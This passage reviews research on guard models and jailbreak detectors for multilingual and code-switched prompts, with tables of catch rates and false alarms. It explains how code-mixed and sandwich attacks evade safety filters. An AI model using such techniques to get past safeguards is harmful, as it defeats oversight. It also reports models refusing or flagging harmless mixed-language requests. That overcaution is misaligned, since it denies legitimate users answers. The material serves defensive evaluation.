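For MD-Judge, the F1 score on mixed prompts was 49.6%, so it caught 0.496 ÷ 1.504 = 33% of them. Its F1 score in English was 92.3%. The same conversion gives these shares for all four guards:

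| Guard model | English | Other languages | CSRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 90% | 72% | 76% |
| MD-Judge | 86% | 23% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60% | 46% | 46% |

Every guard performed worse on code-switched prompts than on English ones, and Yang and colleagues emphasise this drop. But the middle column shows a drop of about the same size for prompts written in a single language other than English, and a larger one for MD-Judge. These guards had trouble with languages other than English, and mixing languages added almost no further difficulty.

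This test contains only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. Aegis-Defensive caught the most, but on a separate set that included harmless prompts, it wrongly flagged many of the harmless ones in low-resource languages.

Some newer guards do better. For *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. The model writes an explanation before its verdict. Later stages of training added prompts with slang and references to local places and food, so that it would see more than literal translations. They then compared it with five other guards on CSRT and sandwich versions of MultiJail. The table again shows the share of harmful prompts caught, calculated from F1 scores. It is approximate wherever the published score is an average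 over several languages or mixtures:

| Guard model | English | CSRT | One language, averaged | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 97% | 94% | 93% | 86% |
| GuardReasoner | 91% | 87% | 74% | 65% |
| WildGuard | 91% | 69% | 46% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68% | 63% | 63% | 5% |
| DuoGuard | 83% | 55% | 35% | under 1% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 77% | 30% | 22% | 1% |

In the tests by Yoo and colleagues, chat models were only slightly more likely to answer a request in a sandwich than one translated into Javanese. In the sandwich column here, however, the share of harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 caught fell from 63% to about 5%. This is probably because a guard gives one verdict on the whole prompt, and most of a sandwich is harmless. If so, splitting the prompt is a sensible remedy, even if X-Guard's own translator is weak.

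Performance dropped least on both kinds of mixture for MrGuard and GuardReasoner, the two guards that write out their reasoning. GuardReasoner's training data was entirely English, so multilingual training data can't be the whole explanation. But the guards also differ in training data and base model. This test set again has no harmless prompts, so it can't measure false alarms.

Other developers have focused on covering more languages. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained guards on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, mostly machine translations but including 430,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. They found that including the real conversations made the guards more robust to code-switched text. On MultiJail in languages other than English, their best guard scored an F1 of 86.4%, against 80.9% for Google's moderation service and 66.9% for OpenAI's.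 *CREST* (2025) reduces the number of training languages by grouping 100 languages into clusters and training a guard on one or two well-resourced languages from each, 13 in total.

### Mixed prompts written by people

The CSRT and sandwich prompts are artificial. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) collected prompts for image generators from students and others at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. Participants could write in any language or mixture of languages, and submitted prompts that had produced an image they considered harmful.

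The researchers took the code-mixed prompts and made an English version of each by translating only the non-English words. They then ran both versions through two filters, Google's guard model ShieldGemma and Perspective API:

| Verdict | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Flagged only the English version | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Flagged only the mixed version | 1.57% | 4.97% |
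| Flagged both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma flagged only 5.46% of the English versions, so the 2.13% means that it passed 39% of the prompts it had flagged in English when they were code-mixed. For Perspective API the share was about 25%. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that code-mixed prompts can get past filters that would catch the English versions.

That is true of individual prompts, but both filters also did the reverse nearly as often, flagging mixed prompts whose English versions they passed (third row). ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the English versions and 4.90% of the mixed ones, and Perspective API flagged 20.93% and 20.63%. So the filters were about as strict on mixed text as on English, but inconsistent about which prompts they flagged.

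It is also unclear which verdicts were right. The organisers had encouraged prompts with innocent wording, so a filter that checks only the text might reasonably pass many of them. At least one verdict looks plainly wrong. A request for a picture of a man holding a rope passed in English, but a filter flagged it when the word for "rope" was in another language.

### Detecting intent in any language

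Another approach is to train a detector whose decisions depend little on the language of the prompt. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built one called MLJailDe in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*. They started with 270 jailbreak prompts and 270 harmless prompts in English. A language model translated each prompt three times into each of ten low-resource languages, including Bengali, Burmese and Swahili, and then translated the results back into English. The researchers discarded translations whose meaning had changed.

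They also checked the translations, keeping a harmless prompt only if it got much the same answer as the original and a jailbreak only if it still worked. More of the jailbreaks failed, which left 2,232 harmless examples and 1,239 jailbreaks for training.

The detector turns each prompt into a list of 128 numbers, scaled so that the similarity *s* between two prompts runs from −1 to 1. Training pulls prompts of the same kind together, whatever their language, and pushes jailbreaks and harmless prompts apart. For a prompt *i* and another prompt *p* of the same kind, the penalty is

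−log[e^(*s*(*i*,*p*)/0.1) ÷ Σ e^(*s*(*i*,*j*)/0.1)]

where the sum runs over all the other prompts *j* in the training batch. Suppose a batch contains an English jailbreak, its Tamil translation and one harmless English prompt. If the English jailbreak has a similarity of 0.9 to the Tamil one and 0.5 to the harmless one, the penalty is about 0.02. If the detector has grouped the prompts by language instead, and the two similarities are swapped, the penalty is about 4.02. Training adds this to an ordinary classification penalty in which each jailbreak counts about 1.8 times as much as a harmless prompt, to make up for their smaller number.

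The test set had 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts, each in English and the ten other languages, or 660 prompts in all. Jiang and colleagues compared MLJailDe with other detectors, including general chat models that they simply asked to classify each prompt. They report precision and recall, and because half the prompts were harmless, the false-alarm rate follows:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

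| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Prompts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLJailDe | 97.3% | 0.3% | 38.06 |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 9.1% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100.0% | 17.0% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.4% | 11.8% | 0.78 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 2.7% | 6.63 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 28.5% | 1.5% | 0.30 |

The chat models missed very few jailbreaks but flagged many harmless prompts. MLJailDe seems to avoid both problems, though its row shows the best of five training runs. Across all five, it caught an average of 96.6% of jailbreaks and flagged an average of about 1.9% of harmless prompts (range 0.3% to 3.0%). Even these averages may be a little optimistic, because the researchers tracked performance on the test set throughout training and the published F1 score of 98.5% matches the best point in training.

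Most of the improvement came from the multilingual data. Trained on English alone, MLJailDe caught only 10.6% of the jailbreaks. An ordinary classifier with the same base model and multilingual training data had an F1 score of 96.8%, within the range of MLJailDe's five runs (96.6% to 98.5%). The special training objective may help, but this comparison gives little evidence that it does.

The detector also worked on languages it had not seen in training. When the researchers held out each language in turn and tested on it, the average F1 score was 97.1%. Burmese scored lowest, at 87.7%, and the detector missed a sixth of the Burmese jailbreaks. These results are encouraging for mixed-language prompts, but each test prompt was in a single language. The sandwich results for guard models suggest that good performance across separate languages may not carry over to a prompt that combines them.

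### Training the chat model itself

If a prompt gets through, the next safeguard is the chat model's tendency to refuse. Deng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small amount of multilingual safety data could cut ChatGPT's unsafe replies by more than half, but *The Language Barrier* found that training directly in low-resource languages often achieved little. Later methods therefore try to spread safety behaviour from languages where it is already strong.

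*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to make its internal representations in different languages more collinear, according to Jiang and colleagues. Two vectors are collinear if they lie along the same line, as (3, 4) and (6, 8) do. If a request in Swahili produces activations along the same line as its English version, a refusal learned in English is more likely to carry over.

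A model can refuse one prompt and answer another even when their activations are collinear. In the earlier invented example of a refusal score, the average harmful English prompt had activations (5, 2) and scored 5.2, above the cut-off of 2.7. A translation with activations (2.5, 1) would be collinear with it but would score 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, just below the cut-off, so the model would answer. Real models rescale their activations between layers, so the length of the activation vector may matter less than it does here.

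*Multilingual Collaborative Defense* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses several languages together to train a safety prompt, which is added to each user request and steers the model towards refusing harmful ones. This is easier to deploy than retraining the model, but the model has to process the safety prompt with every request.

Jiang and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea, a hand-written reminder to respond responsibly. They wrapped each of their 660 test prompts in the reminder and sent them to GPT-4.1 mini, which refused 75.8% of the jailbreaks and about 2% of the harmless prompts. They did not report how many it refused without the reminder, so the gain is unknown. They also identified refusals by searching for English phrases, so the count may be too low.

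Gupta and colleagues recommend adding code-mixed attacks to the safety training data. That seems right, as long as developers also add harmless code-mixed prompts. Otherwise, the model may learn to treat language mixing itself as a sign of danger.

### Screening the reply

A filter on the model's reply only has to recognise harmful content, not the attack that produced it. This could help with CSRT prompts, since models tend to answer them in English, the language guards handle best. Replies to sandwich attacks are harder to filter because each answer is in a different language, and language models tend to rate such replies as less harmful than their translations.

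In single-language tests, replies were harder than prompts for some guards, including the most accurate one. Kumar and colleagues report these F1 scores on a test set that covers 17 languages:

| Guard model | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (best version) | 87.1% | 74.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60.9% | 63.6% |
| DuoGuard | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| MD-Judge | 43.5% | 49.1% |

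PolyGuard had two advantages in this comparison. Its training data came from the same source as the test set, and it was built to judge the reply separately. The other guards gave a single verdict on the prompt and reply together, so they may have flagged a safe refusal because the request before it was harmful.

Some of the apparent errors may reflect disputed labels, which no guard can match. When Kumar and colleagues had three people label each prompt and reply in a sample as harmful or safe, agreement was only moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). The majority label for a text and for its translation nearly always matched (alpha of 0.94), so translation did not cause the disagreement.

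Llama Guard 3 was the strongest of the older guards here, but its accuracy on replies varied by language in the X-Guard study. It labelled 92.4% of the 500 English replies correctly. In seven other languages that Meta lists as supported, its accuracy ranged from 72.8% in Hindi to 87.2% in French. X-Guard, which translates text into English first, did better in Hindi, German, Portuguese and Thai but worse in French, Italian and Spanish. Translating everything into English is therefore not clearly better or worse than using a multilingual guard, even for widely spoken languages.

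Running a prompt guard and a reply guard together catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. If each catches 80% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless conversations, and their errors are independent, the pair would catch 96% of attacks (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) and flag almost 4% of harmless conversations. In practice, both guards will often make errors on the same text, so the gain would be smaller.

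### Delay

Safeguards also take time. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, with prompts averaging about 1,500 tokens, MLJailDe took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt and GPT-5 took about 14 seconds. The gap is due to both model size and set-up, since MLJailDe ran on two local graphics processors and GPT-5 ran as an online service. Still, a 14-second wait before every answer would be unacceptable in most products.

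Guards that write out their reasoning, such as MrGuard and X-Guard, fall somewhere in between. They have to generate several sentences before reaching a verdict, and X-Guard also has to translate. Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, but a service that screens replies can't do this if it waits to check the complete reply.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half the prompts in the MLJailDe test were jailbreaks. In ordinary use nearly all prompts are harmless, and this changes what an alarm means. If a share *b* of prompts are attacks, and a detector catches a share *r* of them and flags a share *f* of harmless prompts, then

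share of alarms that are real = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day and one in a thousand is an attack. That makes 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless prompts. With the error rates from the test, the detectors would produce:

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLJailDe, best run | 97 | 303 | 24% |
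| MLJailDe, average run | 97 | 1,937 | 5% |
| GPT-5 | almost 100 | 9,082 | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 16,953 | 0.6% |

On the test set, 98% of the average run's alarms were real, but here only 5% are, with the same detector. The best run's figures are also uncertain because they depend on a single false alarm among 330 harmless prompts. Those were only 30 different prompts, each in eleven languages, which is too few to establish a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

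One way to reduce the harm is to send flagged prompts to a slower, second check instead of refusing them. With MLJailDe's average run, only about 2% of prompts would need it. If GPT-5 did the second check and its errors were independent of MLJailDe's, false alarms would fall from 1,937 to about 176, and roughly a third of the remaining alarms would be real. This is the best case, because the errors are probably related. Users with flagged prompts would also still have to wait.

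### People who mix languages every day

False alarms are a particular concern for people who code-switch, as Gupta and colleagues say millions do on social media and in messages. The closest thing to a measured false-alarm rate comes from the harmless requests in the speech experiment by Ceccatelli and colleagues. The models neither answered nor deflected 24.5% of these requests when they were in a single language and 27.6% when they mixed languages other than English, so they must have refused them.

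Mixing therefore raised wrongful refusals by only about three percentage points, while deflections rose by twelve. For these users, the bigger problem was that the models failed to address the question. The refusal rates are much higher than they would be in everyday conversation because the researchers chose harmless requests that sounded like harmful ones.

In the image-prompt study, ShieldGemma flagged 1.57% of the prompts only in their code-mixed form, and Perspective API flagged 4.97%. These rates are upper limits on the false alarms caused by mixing, since some of the prompts probably deserved a flag. The prompts came from people who were trying to provoke failures, so the rates can't be applied directly to ordinary messages.

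A guard with a low overall false-alarm rate can still wrongly flag code-switched prompts more often than others. Suppose 10% of a service's prompts are code-switched, and its guard wrongly flags 3% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is only 1.2%, but code-switched prompts account for a quarter of the false alarms. To notice this, a developer would have to measure the rate separately for code-switched prompts, ideally comparing each prompt with a single-language translation.
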